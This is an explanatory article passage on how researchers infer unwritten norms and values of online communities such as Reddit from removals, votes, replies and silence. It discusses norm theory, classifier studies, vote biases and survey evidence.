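# Inferring the unwritten norms and values of online communities with language models

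## Norms, values and approval in online communities

An online community is a group of people who interact mainly by posting and replying on a shared site. Members hold one another to expectations about what to post and how to word it, and many of these expectations are unwritten. Researchers have begun to use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to infer them from discussion records that show which comments members rewarded, voted down or let pass. Much of this work uses Reddit, a site made up of many separate forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/".

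Scientists answer readers' questions in r/askscience, which people parody in r/shittyaskscience. The Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, picked out a question from the parody forum about whether humanity would evolve wings if we regularly threw large numbers of people out of a plane. A user replied, "It is much more likely that humanity would evolve to be really bouncy." That is a good answer in r/shittyaskscience, but r/askscience users would downvote it and a moderator could delete it. The parody forum's founder said he had the idea after posting terrible comments in r/askscience and getting downvoted.

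Part of this contrast is written down. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, a study of norms in 13 subreddits, note that r/askscience has a written rule against jokes and memes. The bouncy reply therefore breaks an explicit norm, meaning one that the community or its moderators have written down. A serious reply to the plane question describing how the writer once fell off a roof and walked away would also be out of place, because r/askscience discourages personal anecdotes. Park and colleagues class this norm as implicit, meaning that the community upholds it without having written it down. The parody forum presumably has implicit norms too. A careful paragraph on natural selection would not fit the forum's purpose, even though it would offend nobody there.

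Setman and Kelly (2020) define norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community, and that work even if nobody codifies them. A value is a broader ideal, such as accuracy or humour, that a community's norms serve. The ban on jokes and the dislike of anecdotes in r/askscience both plausibly serve accuracy. Values are harder to pin down than norms because the same norm could serve several of them. The dislike of anecdotes might equally come from a wish to keep threads short.

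### Votes, scores and moderators

Reddit's users write posts, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) points out that these users are largely anonymous, with little on their profiles and rarely a photograph. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so it doesn't show how many people voted or how divided they were. A comment with 200 upvotes and 195 downvotes has the same score as one with five upvotes and no downvotes.

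Reddit sets only baseline rules, such as those against drug sales and harassment, and leaves the rest to each subreddit. Quartz's *Reddit grows up on its way to an IPO* contrasts this with Facebook and Twitter, which wrote detailed rules centrally and paid contractors to enforce them. Reddit's moderators are unpaid volunteers who write their subreddit's rules, usually display them in a sidebar, and can enforce them by removing comments or banning users.

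In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules across 5,225 Reddit communities. But written rules are only part of how a subreddit governs itself. According to Reddit's own policy, rules and moderators shape a community's culture explicitly, while votes and discussion shape it implicitly.

### What people do and what they approve of

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished two everyday meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. People confuse the two because they usually coincide, but they can differ, as the psychologists showed in studies of littering.

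The researchers scattered handbills, wrappers and cups on the floor of a hospital parking garage on some occasions and cleaned it on others. They then tucked a handbill under every windscreen wiper and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. In the littered garage 41% dropped it on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Some of the drivers had just seen an accomplice walk by and drop a handbill, which was meant to draw their attention to the floor. Among them, 54% littered in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. When the accomplice walked past without dropping anything, the figures were 32% and 14%. People in general disapproved of littering throughout, but the evidence about what others did, and how noticeable it was, changed. Drivers who saw someone litter a clean floor littered less than those who did not (6% against 14%), but that difference was too small to be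 statistically reliable on its own.

How often a kind of comment appears on a subreddit doesn't show whether members approve of it. For example, a forum might fill up with one-line guesses that most of its readers dislike. The number of guesses would give the descriptive norm, but only the reactions to them would bear on the injunctive norm.

Those reactions are sanctions, which include rewards as well as punishments and range from a vote or a removal to a pointed silence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, a theoretical paper mostly from Google DeepMind, add that a sanction can work without reaching its target, because bystanders who see or hear of it learn what the group disapproves of. For example, everyone who scrolls past a heavily downvoted comment can see its score. They also point out that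 people often sanction for reasons other than teaching a norm. Joining in the condemnation of a transgressor is an easy way to show which group one belongs to, and when thousands do it at once, the group can look more unanimous than it is.

### Bicchieri's account of a social norm

None of this yet explains why anybody follows a norm. The most widely used philosophical answer builds norms out of beliefs and preferences. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, starts from a rule, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough number of people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it provided that:

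- they believe enough other people follow it (empirical expectations), and
- they believe enough other people expect them to follow it, and may also want them to and be ready to reward or punish them (normative expectations).

The word "provided" makes Bicchieri's test counterfactual. A rule passes only if I would no longer want to follow it if I came to believe that others had stopped following it or did not expect me to. Brushing one's teeth fails the test because, although nearly everyone does it, one would carry on if nobody else did. Refraining from murder also fails, since for most people it does not depend on what others do. Bicchieri would call the first a habit and the second a moral norm.

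A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023), which Bicchieri co-wrote, distinguishes it from a personal normative belief, which is one's own view of what people ought to do. A community member may think anecdotes are harmless but not post any because they think the regulars would object. According to the entry, often only the belief about others affects behaviour.

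Bicchieri uses "social norm" only for situations where following the norm conflicts with self-interest. For example, two regulars in r/askscience might each be choosing between a serious answer and a joke. Each would most like to be the only one joking, because they would get the laughs and the forum would still be worth reading. Their second choice is for both to answer seriously, their third is for both to joke, and their last is to be the only serious one. In game theory, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by joking whatever the other does, so both joke and end up worse off than if both had answered seriously.

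A norm changes people's preferences. For someone who follows it and whose expectations hold, the outcomes rank, from best to worst, as both sober, both joking, joking alone and sober alone. This makes two outcomes stable, both sober or both joking, and which one occurs depends on what each person expects of the other. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, because enough people may be willing to stay sober if others do, but nobody currently believes that others will.

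Bicchieri uses the terms "descriptive norm" and "convention" for cases where people's interests don't conflict. Her definition of a descriptive norm is narrower than Cialdini's, since people must do the same thing because they expect others to do it, as with a fashion. The habit of giving absurd answers in r/shittyaskscience may be only a descriptive norm, since the people who go there want to make jokes anyway. It may instead be a social norm, if they also feel that others would hold a straight answer against them. The kind of norm depends on the expectations and motives behind the behavior. In Bicchieri's examples, dressing down on Fridays in an office is a fashion that anyone may ignore, while a street gang's dress code can be a test of loyalty, with punishment for those who fail it.

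### What a discussion log can and cannot reveal

A subreddit log typically contains the text, times and scores of posts and comments, and sometimes traces of what moderators removed. For Bicchieri's conditions, it provides good evidence of behaviour and partial evidence of sanctions. It provides little evidence of knowledge of the rule or of expectations, apart from occasional explicit comments such as "we don't do that here", and almost none of whether anyone's preference is conditional.

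Behaviour can be a misleading guide to a community's norms in several ways. The simplest is that when a prohibition works, there are few violations to observe. If r/askscience contains few anecdotes, members may disapprove of them, moderators may delete them quickly, or few people may have a relevant story. Bicchieri makes the general point that without knowing what people believe, one cannot tell whether a behaviour is missing because of a norm or for another reason.

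People also dodge norms they recognise. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player proposed how to share $10 with another. The options were an even split, an $8 to $2 split in the proposer's favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the even split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know they had done so. When the other player could not tell whether an $8 to $2 split resulted from a coin toss or the proposer had chosen it deliberately, it became the most common choice. Judged by the splits alone, the group would have seemed to care little about fairness.

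People can also make the opposite error and underestimate how many others share their view. Landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s all told an interviewer that they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people privately agree with one another but each believes they are the exception. A norm that most members of a community dislike can survive this way, because each member assumes that the others comply because they believe in it.

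Reddit votes are anonymous, so a vote may be closer to a private opinion than a public reply is. But a score at best totals what the voters themselves liked, while a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. The two are connected indirectly, because members see scores and presumably form their expectations partly from them. A log therefore preserves some of the evidence from which people learned a norm, but not what they concluded from it.

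Experimenters who want to measure expectations ask people about them directly. In a procedure the encyclopedia entry also covers, Krupka and Weber had people rate how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common answer. The reward gives participants a reason to report what they think the group thinks, which nothing in an ordinary log does.

One could object that Bicchieri's definition requires too much. The political scientist Robert Axelrod says a norm exists wherever people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not, and a good log could come close to settling whether that is so. Leibo and colleagues give a similar definition, in which a behaviour is normative when a widespread pattern of sanctioning encourages it and people keep up that pattern because of precedent. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, by contrast,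 require that many members hold the relevant attitude and that many know this, and a log is no more useful for applying their definition than for applying Bicchieri's. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, rejects the starting point that Bicchieri shares with much of the field, arguing that norms should not be defined in terms of individuals' attitudes and preferences.

A known weakness of the purely behavioural definitions is that some norms involve no sanctions and people often comply when nobody could catch them. It is therefore safer to read a pattern of votes as evidence of what a community rewards and punishes. Calling the pattern a social norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires asking the members.

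### Norms that have no standard wording

Asking people about their norms also has limits, because they can apply some norms that they cannot state. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if the community shares a standard wording for it, whether or not anyone has entered it in a rule book, and implicit otherwise. Laws are explicit, and so are proverbs such as "better late than never", which no institution enforces. The norm for how close to stand to someone in conversation is implicit. If asked, members of a single community will name different distances or hold up their hands to show one, but they mostly agree on when someone is standing too close.

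The two ways of separating explicit from implicit norms classify some cases differently. If the regulars of r/askscience all say "no anecdotes" in those words, the norm is explicit by Leibo and colleagues' definition even if the sidebar omits it. One of their own examples is also hard to classify. They say that if everyone thinks one should drive at 75 miles per hour on a road with a posted limit of 65, the 75 is an implicit norm, though it seems easy to put into words.

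Still, the criterion identifies a real difficulty. The limit on sarcasm in a given subreddit is probably like conversational distance, in that members have no sentence in mind for a researcher to recover, and any sentence the researcher writes is a paraphrase. This is one reason to measure approval along a scale, as in Jackson's return potential model from the 1960s, instead of looking for a rule. Interviews may not supply the wording either. Leibo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt on people who firmly condemn an act, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and go on condemning it after giving up each reason they offer.

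### Language models, classifiers and embeddings

A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Developers train it on very large amounts of text by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its estimates, to improve those estimates. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific collection of text, such as the comments of one subreddit.

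Leibo and colleagues, who argue that norms of appropriateness are a better guide for AI than alignment to a shared goal, use language models as an analogy for how norms work in people. An explicit norm is like a sentence in the prompt, which one can read and quote, while an implicit norm is like something in the weights, which affects every response but is written nowhere. The analogy also suggests that a language model might be useful for inferring unwritten norms, because a model trained on a community's discussions could have picked up regularities that its members never put into words. Researchers would still need to test whether it has picked up the right ones.

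A classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories, such as polite and rude, usually with a probability attached. It learns from examples labelled by people or another model, so it reproduces the labellers' idea of rudeness, which can differ from the community's. In a forum where members greet each other with insults, a classifier trained elsewhere will label many of these greetings as hostile.

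An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content or use receive similar lists. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two embeddings, treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. What counts as similar depends on how the developers trained the model. Many models would give the bouncy reply and a sober reply about natural selection fairly similar embeddings because both are about evolution, although r/askscience would welcome only one of them.

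## Choosing the signal: removals, votes, replies and silence

To infer a community's norms from its log, a researcher has to decide which reactions to count as approval or disapproval. The main candidates are removals by moderators and votes, replies or silence from members. These signals come from different people, so two studies of the same subreddit can infer different norms if one uses removals and the other uses votes.

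### Norms from removed comments

Reddit hides the text of a comment once a moderator removes it, which makes removals hard to study afterwards. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues therefore saved comments as people posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove everything beneath an offending comment without judging each reply. They kept the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals, which left about 2.8 million removed comments.

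For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that its moderators had left up. They then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through all 100 classifiers to guess, for example, whether moderators of r/askscience would have removed a comment from the basketball forum r/nba. Grouping the removed comments by their wording would have been simpler but less useful, because the groups would mostly have reflected topics such as basketball rather than the norms the comments broke.

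Subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree went into the same cluster. There were ten clusters, four of which held a single subreddit, and r/askscience was one of those four. The researchers then looked for norms at different levels:

- Macro norms hold across most of Reddit. They came from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers marked for removal.
- Meso norms hold within a cluster. They came from comments that classifiers inside the cluster marked for removal far more often than classifiers outside it.
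- Micro norms hold in one subreddit. They came from comments that its classifier marked for removal and the others mostly did not.

To put the norms into words, the researchers sorted the comments at each level into topics with a program that looks for words that occur together. Three people read ten comments from each topic and wrote down what seemed to be wrong with them. They identified 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms. Most of the macro norms were against abuse, such as racist slurs and personal attacks, but one was against criticising moderators. In four of the ten clusters, including the one that held only r/askscience, moderators removed comments that only said thank you, perhaps because these clutter the thread for other readers. In r/AskReddit they removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade it.

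The micro norms for r/askscience included ones against personal anecdotes, diet advice and half-remembered high-school science. Chandrasekharan and colleagues say the subreddit's comment rules forbade anecdotes, but Park and colleagues, working several years later, classify the same norm as implicit. Rules change, and moderators may spread them over several pages, so whether a norm counts as unwritten depends partly on when and where a researcher looked.

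The evidence is strongest for the macro norms. The classifiers had a mean F1 score of 71.4%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed) and recall (the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged). When half the comments are removals, flagging every comment scores about 67%, so a typical classifier was a poor guide to its moderators' view of any single comment. If 96 classifiers flag the same comment, their individual errors matter less, although they could all be making the same error.

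Micro norms are less reliable, because the method looks for comments on which one classifier disagrees with the other 99, and that classifier may simply be wrong. The norm reported for the support forum r/creepyPMs, against showing a lack of confidence in one's own position, may be an error of this kind. For 32 of the 100 topics, the three readers could not work out which norm the comments had broken.

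### What removals leave out

A removal records either a moderator's decision or the action of AutoModerator, Reddit's moderation bot, which moderators configure. The 2018 dataset mixes the two, so a removal triggered by a crude list of banned words can look like a considered judgement. Members may also disagree with their moderators. *Thread With Caution* (2022) includes a survey about the rule against rudeness in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Twenty-eight respondents were satisfied with how moderators enforced the rule. But 16 wanted more transparency, nine thought moderators removed too little, seven thought they removed too much and six considered the enforcement biased.

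Moderators don't see everything, so some of the comments they "kept" are violations they missed. Comments can also disappear without a moderator removing them. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) traces what happened to 19,872 comments with objectionable wording on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Commenters had withdrawn 9% themselves, 18% were still up, and 45% had disappeared for reasons the researchers could not establish.

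One remedy is to estimate how much moderators miss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used the 2018 removals to train classifiers that catch 99% of macro-norm violations. Classifiers that sensitive also raise many false alarms, so the researchers paid crowd workers to check a sample of the flagged comments. This works for norms that nearly every subreddit shares. It is riskier for a single community because, as the paper acknowledges, a comment that breaks a macro norm may be acceptable there. In a forum where regulars insult each other for fun, for example, moderators probably leave insults up on purpose.

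No such remedy exists for what Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms, which moderators have never had to enforce because nobody has broken them. Many subreddits would presumably object to someone giving away the ending of a television series. If nobody has done so in a particular subreddit, its classifier has no example to learn from, and running other subreddits' spoilers through it won't help.

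Removals also come without reasons, at least in these data, so the three readers had to guess at them. A browser extension from *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) lets Reddit moderators give reasons themselves, though for rewarding good contributions rather than removing bad ones. Its "Explain" button offers eleven ready-made reasons and a box for writing another, and posts the chosen reason as a public reply. If moderators used it widely, the log would contain statements of what they value, which removals don't provide.

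### Phrases that predict a removal

"Be civil" is a norm in thousands of subreddits, but moderators differ on what counts as uncivil. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) reused the 2018 removals to find these more specific criteria. They also wanted to test whether the criteria predict what moderators do, which earlier studies of norms had mostly not done.

Their method gives every short phrase a score for how strongly it points to removal in a given subreddit. An ordinary classifier can't do this reliably, because it has only ever seen whole comments. Kim and colleagues therefore cut each training comment into two parts, a randomly chosen run of words and everything else with a gap where the run had been. BERT, a small language model from Google, scores each part without seeing the other. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability:

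P(removed) = softmax(score of part 1 + score of part 2)

Softmax is a standard function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1. The model processes each comment in fragments, but training evaluates only its prediction for the whole comment, so it has to learn a score for each fragment that is meaningful on its own. After training, the researchers can enter a phrase of one to nine words and get a probability. They trained one such model per subreddit and collected the results in a table of phrases by subreddit. "Holy shit", for instance, scored 0.84 in r/history and 0.50 on average.

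They tested the models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. Half of the comments had been removed. AUC, the second measure below, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen removed comment higher than a randomly chosen kept one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on the subreddit's removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase-scoring model, using both parts of the comment | 0.80 | 0.89 |
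| Phrase-scoring model, using only three-word windows | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The third row matters most for the phrase table because it shows how well the model can predict from short phrases alone. Its F1 of 0.69 is barely better than that of flagging every comment, but its AUC of 0.83 means the scores rank comments in roughly the right order.

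The last two rows bear on how much the written rules leave out. Giving ChatGPT the rules did not help overall. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because most removals are for things like hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already recognises, and the criteria for the rest often can't be worked out from the rules. However, the two prompts also contained different questions, which could account for some of the difference. One was whether moderators would delete the comment, and the other was whether the rules prohibited it. In certain subreddits the rules did help, but ChatGPT still scored well below BERT, which had been trained on past removals. In r/fantasyfootball the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, while BERT reached 0.82. A stronger chatbot would probably interpret the rules better, but it still couldn't get unwritten criteria from them.

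Two subreddits with large gaps show what such criteria might be. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases like "should I use" predicted removal. People use these phrases to ask about their own team, and the written rules ban separate threads for that, so moderators may have been enforcing an explicit rule. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the data don't show which thread a comment came from. In r/Games, the names of games and companies predicted removal. When the researchers read the comments, they found that many criticized game companies, which no written rule clearly covers. Place names such as "Utah" also scored high, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the moderators are unusually strict about staying on topic.

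The names of games have another possible explanation. The removed comments run from May 2016 to March 2017, but the kept ones come only from October and November 2016. A game that people began discussing in early 2017 would appear almost entirely among the removals, whatever the moderators thought of it.

The word "mod", short for moderator, is a clearer example of a phrase that predicts removal but may not cause it. Its score ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 across subreddits. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 subreddit models marked every one for removal. Among real comments, they found that in 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" had been removed.

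The dataset holds equal numbers of removed and kept comments, though, while moderators on Reddit remove only about 5% of comments. At that rate, a 90% removal rate in the dataset corresponds to about a third of such comments being removed on the site. That is still a lot, and moderators may well dislike any discussion of moderation. But it may also be that most people who mention moderators are complaining, and that the models learned to treat the word as a complaint. Checking a suspicious phrase against harmless comments that contain it, as the researchers did here, is an easy safeguard, but it can't show which of these explanations is right.

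### Who votes, and what a vote means

Votes come from a much larger group than removals do. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that some moderators want members to help regulate the forum by voting. Researchers such as Park and colleagues have therefore read scores as evidence of implicit norms. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, three people compared high- and low-scoring comments under 50 Reddit posts and wrote down what members seemed to prefer. *Uncovering the Internet’s Hidden Values*, by Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, derived values from highly upvoted comments.

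However, people vote for different reasons. Members of r/unpopularopinion are supposed to upvote opinions that really are unpopular. A member quoted in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) complained that people instead upvote opinions they share and merely believe to be unpopular elsewhere. Many users never see the reminder of the voting rule, because Reddit's app doesn't show it. When a post does well enough to reach r/all, Reddit's site-wide front page, people who have never visited the subreddit vote on it too.

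Votes on Stack Overflow are meant to rate the quality of information. *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow* (2022) notes that a well-crafted question could therefore violate people's values and get no downvotes, and that an offensive post with several downvotes might have received them because it was useless.

A low score can mean that a comment is wrong, that it is badly written, that readers dislike its politics, or that it isn't the kind of thing people say in that community. Only the last of these is about a norm of conduct. A researcher can partly separate these causes by comparing comments that make the same point in different ways and by discarding threads that reached r/all.

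### Position bias and herding

Even people who vote for the right reason can only vote on what they see. Comments near the top of a page get more readers and so more votes (position bias). People also tend to vote the way earlier voters did (herding). These effects reinforce each other because sites usually put high-scoring comments at the top. An early joke can therefore score much higher than a better one posted an hour later.

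Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to remove both effects. Their data come from the 120 largest communities on StackExchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. For each vote, they reconstruct what the voter would have seen at that moment, and they model the chance that the vote is positive as:

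P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, and λ measures how strongly those votes sway the community. D is the answer's place on the page, with 1 at the top, and β measures how strongly position sways the community. L is the answer's length relative to the others, and ν is the effect of length. The remaining term, q, is the answer's own quality. After fitting these numbers, the researchers estimate how people would have voted on the same text across a range of positions and earlier tallies, and average the results.

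Suppose two answers each receive three upvotes, one at the top of the page and the other in second place. The model gives the second a slightly higher quality (0.486 against 0.466), because upvotes are harder to get lower down. Now suppose one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, and another gets alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both have a score of zero, but the model rates the first lower (−0.146 against −0.118), because its later upvotes followed the prevailing opinion and its first downvotes went against it.

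Real answers have no known true quality, so Liu and colleagues compared their rankings with two substitutes, the positivity of the comments beneath each answer and a helpfulness rating from GPT-4o. Depending on the substitute and the measure, the adjusted ranking matched the substitutes better than both the raw votes and an earlier correction method did in 74% to 78% of the communities. The agreement was still weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 for raw votes to 0.26 after adjustment, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The method did better in a test where the true quality was known, but the researchers had generated those data from their own model.

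Using GPT-4o's judgement of helpfulness as the substitute is a problem for someone studying norms. That judgement may suit a programming forum, but in r/shittyaskscience it would favour the careful paragraph on natural selection. Correcting the ranking to match it would therefore move the ranking away from the community's norms.

Voters in mathematical communities tended to follow the majority more, and were less swayed by which answers were prominent, than voters in politics and philosophy communities. If subreddits differ in the same way, differences in their raw scores may reflect voting habits as well as norms.

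The method assumes that, apart from length, nothing about an answer affects both its prominence and how people vote on it. This assumption is doubtful, as the researchers partly concede, because they could not observe answers that people read without voting on them. The method also requires the history of votes, but a typical Reddit log has only each comment's final score. Rough substitutes would be to record scores repeatedly as a thread develops, or to compare only comments posted at about the same time under the same post.

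Removing the effect of herding from vote scores is right when the question is what voters would favour if they judged for themselves. But the raw score is better for studying what newcomers learn about a forum, because members form their expectations from the inflated score they see.

### Organised voting

Some people vote to change the result. There is little direct evidence of how this affects inferred norms, but another rating system suggests how few people are needed to change a result. In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system tries to publish only notes that people on different sides find helpful. Its algorithm treats each rating as the sum of a baseline shared by all ratings, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, and a term for how well the note's slant matches the rater's.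 If a note pleases only one side, the last term accounts for its high ratings, so its helpfulness score stays low and it isn't published.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. "Bad" raters marked down notes they could tell were helpful. When about 12% of raters always did this, without coordinating, the algorithm approved none of the helpful notes. It has a filter that drops raters who often disagree with the outcome, but by that point the bad raters had shifted the outcome enough to pass the filter.

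Coordinated raters who attacked only one side's notes could suppress all of that side's helpful notes if they made up about 20% of raters, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group as small as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Even without coordinated raters, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of helpful notes when honest raters varied a lot in how lenient they were.

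The raters were simulated, so these figures show what a minority could do, not how often one tries. The comparison is still worrying for Reddit, whose scores are upvotes minus downvotes, with none of these defences. A dozen people acting together can take a comment with five upvotes to −7. Distorting a norm inferred from thousands of comments would be harder, because the campaign would have to push the same way in most of them, though steady partisan downvoting might do that.

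Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side. The equivalent on Reddit would be a sudden fall in scores for one kind of comment. Norms can also change quickly, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as a link from a hostile forum, to attribute the fall to manipulation.

### Replies

People can explain their judgments in replies. In r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), members answer with a standard code for their verdict, ideally with a short justification, and upvote the verdicts they agree with. This makes approval unusually easy to interpret. But the norms it reveals are mostly about how to treat friends and relatives, rather than how to post in r/AmItheAsshole.

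In other communities, a critical reply is harder to interpret. Members of r/changemyview are expected to argue with the original poster, so everyone may be behaving well even in a thread full of objections. The most useful replies comment on the behaviour itself. On Stack Overflow, commenters are quick to object when a post violates their values, and *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow* reports that some downvotes follow such an objection. The comment then suggests a reason for the downvotes, although it may also have prompted them.

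*Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) describes how users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, responded when new kinds of people joined their discussions. Some explained the community's expectations to the newcomers, some rebuked them and some did both. Others blocked people or left. Users disagreed about what the norms were, and even about whether the newcomers had made things worse. A researcher who collected only the rebukes would have found a clear norm and missed the dispute over it.

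People also use replies to infer norms. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) is about content creators who pin offensive comments to the top of the discussion for everyone to see. One transgender creator had reported a comment that read "Gas chamber", and Instagram had replied that it was not hate speech. Pinning such comments lets creators see how others react, and pushback reassures them that the comment broke a shared norm and that they weren't just being sensitive. The creator learns something close to a normative expectation, which is what other people think one ought not to say. But the people who respond are mostly the creator's own followers, so the norm may not be shared far beyond them.

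People who reply are a small and unusually motivated part of the audience. As Leibo and colleagues point out, some of them condemn someone who breaks a norm mainly to show which side they are on. Counting how many different members make the same objection across many threads helps keep a few vocal members from skewing the results. Moderators often delete replies along with the offending comment, so a log collected later will be missing many of the replies in which members explained what was wrong.

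### Silence

The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* found that Reddit users moderate their tone after getting downvotes, but found no equivalent effect from positive feedback. Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, reports that downvoted users also tend to post more afterwards. This appears to conflict with a warning in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, that downvotes can discourage legitimate conversation. Both could be true, because a study of downvoted users misses anyone who never posted.

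In the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Their view then looks rarer than it is, which makes others who share it less willing to speak. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for this in political subreddits. Because the views they were after might be missing from existing posts, they had GPT-4 propose 40 controversial topics, each with two opposing views. They discarded the confusing ones, asked active members of r/politics and r/worldnews to weed out the irrelevant ones, and drew 11 at random from the remaining 30. They also mixed each topic with four real ones from the subreddit and asked members which didn't belong. Members picked the invented topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

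In the survey, people chose topics that suited the subreddits they were active in. They said which view they agreed with and whether they thought most members in that subreddit shared it. They then rated how likely they would be to post that view and to upvote it if someone else posted it. The researchers kept only responses where the person thought the subreddit should allow the view. After other checks, they had 439 responses from 58 people, covering 12 subreddits.

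When people believed they were in the minority, they were likely to post their view in 27.9% of cases, compared with about half for majority views. The paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8% for majority views, which add up to 100%, so one of them is presumably the share who were not likely to post. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how strongly people held the view and how often they usually posted.

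Upvoting showed a smaller gap. Respondents were likely to upvote 65.4% of the views they held but thought were in the minority, compared with 83.0% of the views they held and thought most members shared. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other factors.

If a subreddit had 40 members who held one view and 60 who held the other, everyone knew which view was more common, and people acted as the survey respondents said they would, the minority would write between 26% and 28% of the comments. If both views were posted, the minority would cast about 34% of the upvotes. Votes would therefore reflect the split more accurately than comments, but they can't reveal a view that nobody posts.

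A model trained on the subreddit's comments might take a view's rarity as a sign that the community rejects it, yet these survey respondents all thought the subreddit should allow the views in question. One could reply that people who keep quiet because others would object are complying with a norm. Zhao and colleagues asked what each person thought the subreddit should allow, but not what they believed other members thought. Most members might tolerate a view while believing that the rest would not, which would be pluralistic ignorance again. Whether a norm loses authority when many members silently reject it is a separate question.

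The survey asked 58 people what they would do in political forums, so its percentages may not hold for forums on other topics. People who felt in the minority were less willing to post in subreddits where moderators removed more submissions. The survey can't show that the removals caused this, but if they did, the subreddits with the most removals to study would also be those whose comments represent their members least well.

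Silence can also be a response to a comment. If a joke gets no replies and hardly any votes, readers may have pointedly ignored it, or it may have been posted too late for anyone to see it. Without a count of views, a researcher can rarely tell which happened, so leaving such comments out is safer than counting them as rejected.

### Matching the signal to the question

Comparing signals can be more informative than choosing one. If members of r/askscience upvote a joke and a moderator then removes it, the joke breaks a norm that the moderators hold but the members may not share. A researcher with only the removals or only the scores would miss that disagreement.

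| Signal | Question it can answer | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | What do moderators take down? | Whether a bot did it, and how much moderators never saw |
| Moderators' stated reasons | Which norm did they think they were applying? | Whether they picked a stock reason that only roughly fits |
| Raw scores | What approval did members see and learn from? | Whether outsiders or an organised group voted |
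| Scores adjusted for position and herding | What would voters favour if they judged each comment by itself? | Whether a history of the votes exists |
| Replies about behaviour | Why do members object? | How many different members say so, and whether others dispute it |
| Rarity of a kind of comment | What do people commonly post? | How members and moderators treated the few examples |
| Survey that includes people who rarely post | What do members leave unsaid, and what do they think others expect? | Whether the respondents resemble the membership |

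## Choosing what to look for: fixed scales, value lists or open extraction

Votes and removals show which comments a community liked or rejected, but not what it liked or disliked about them. To find out, a researcher has to describe the comments using some set of traits, and the study will miss any trait outside that set.

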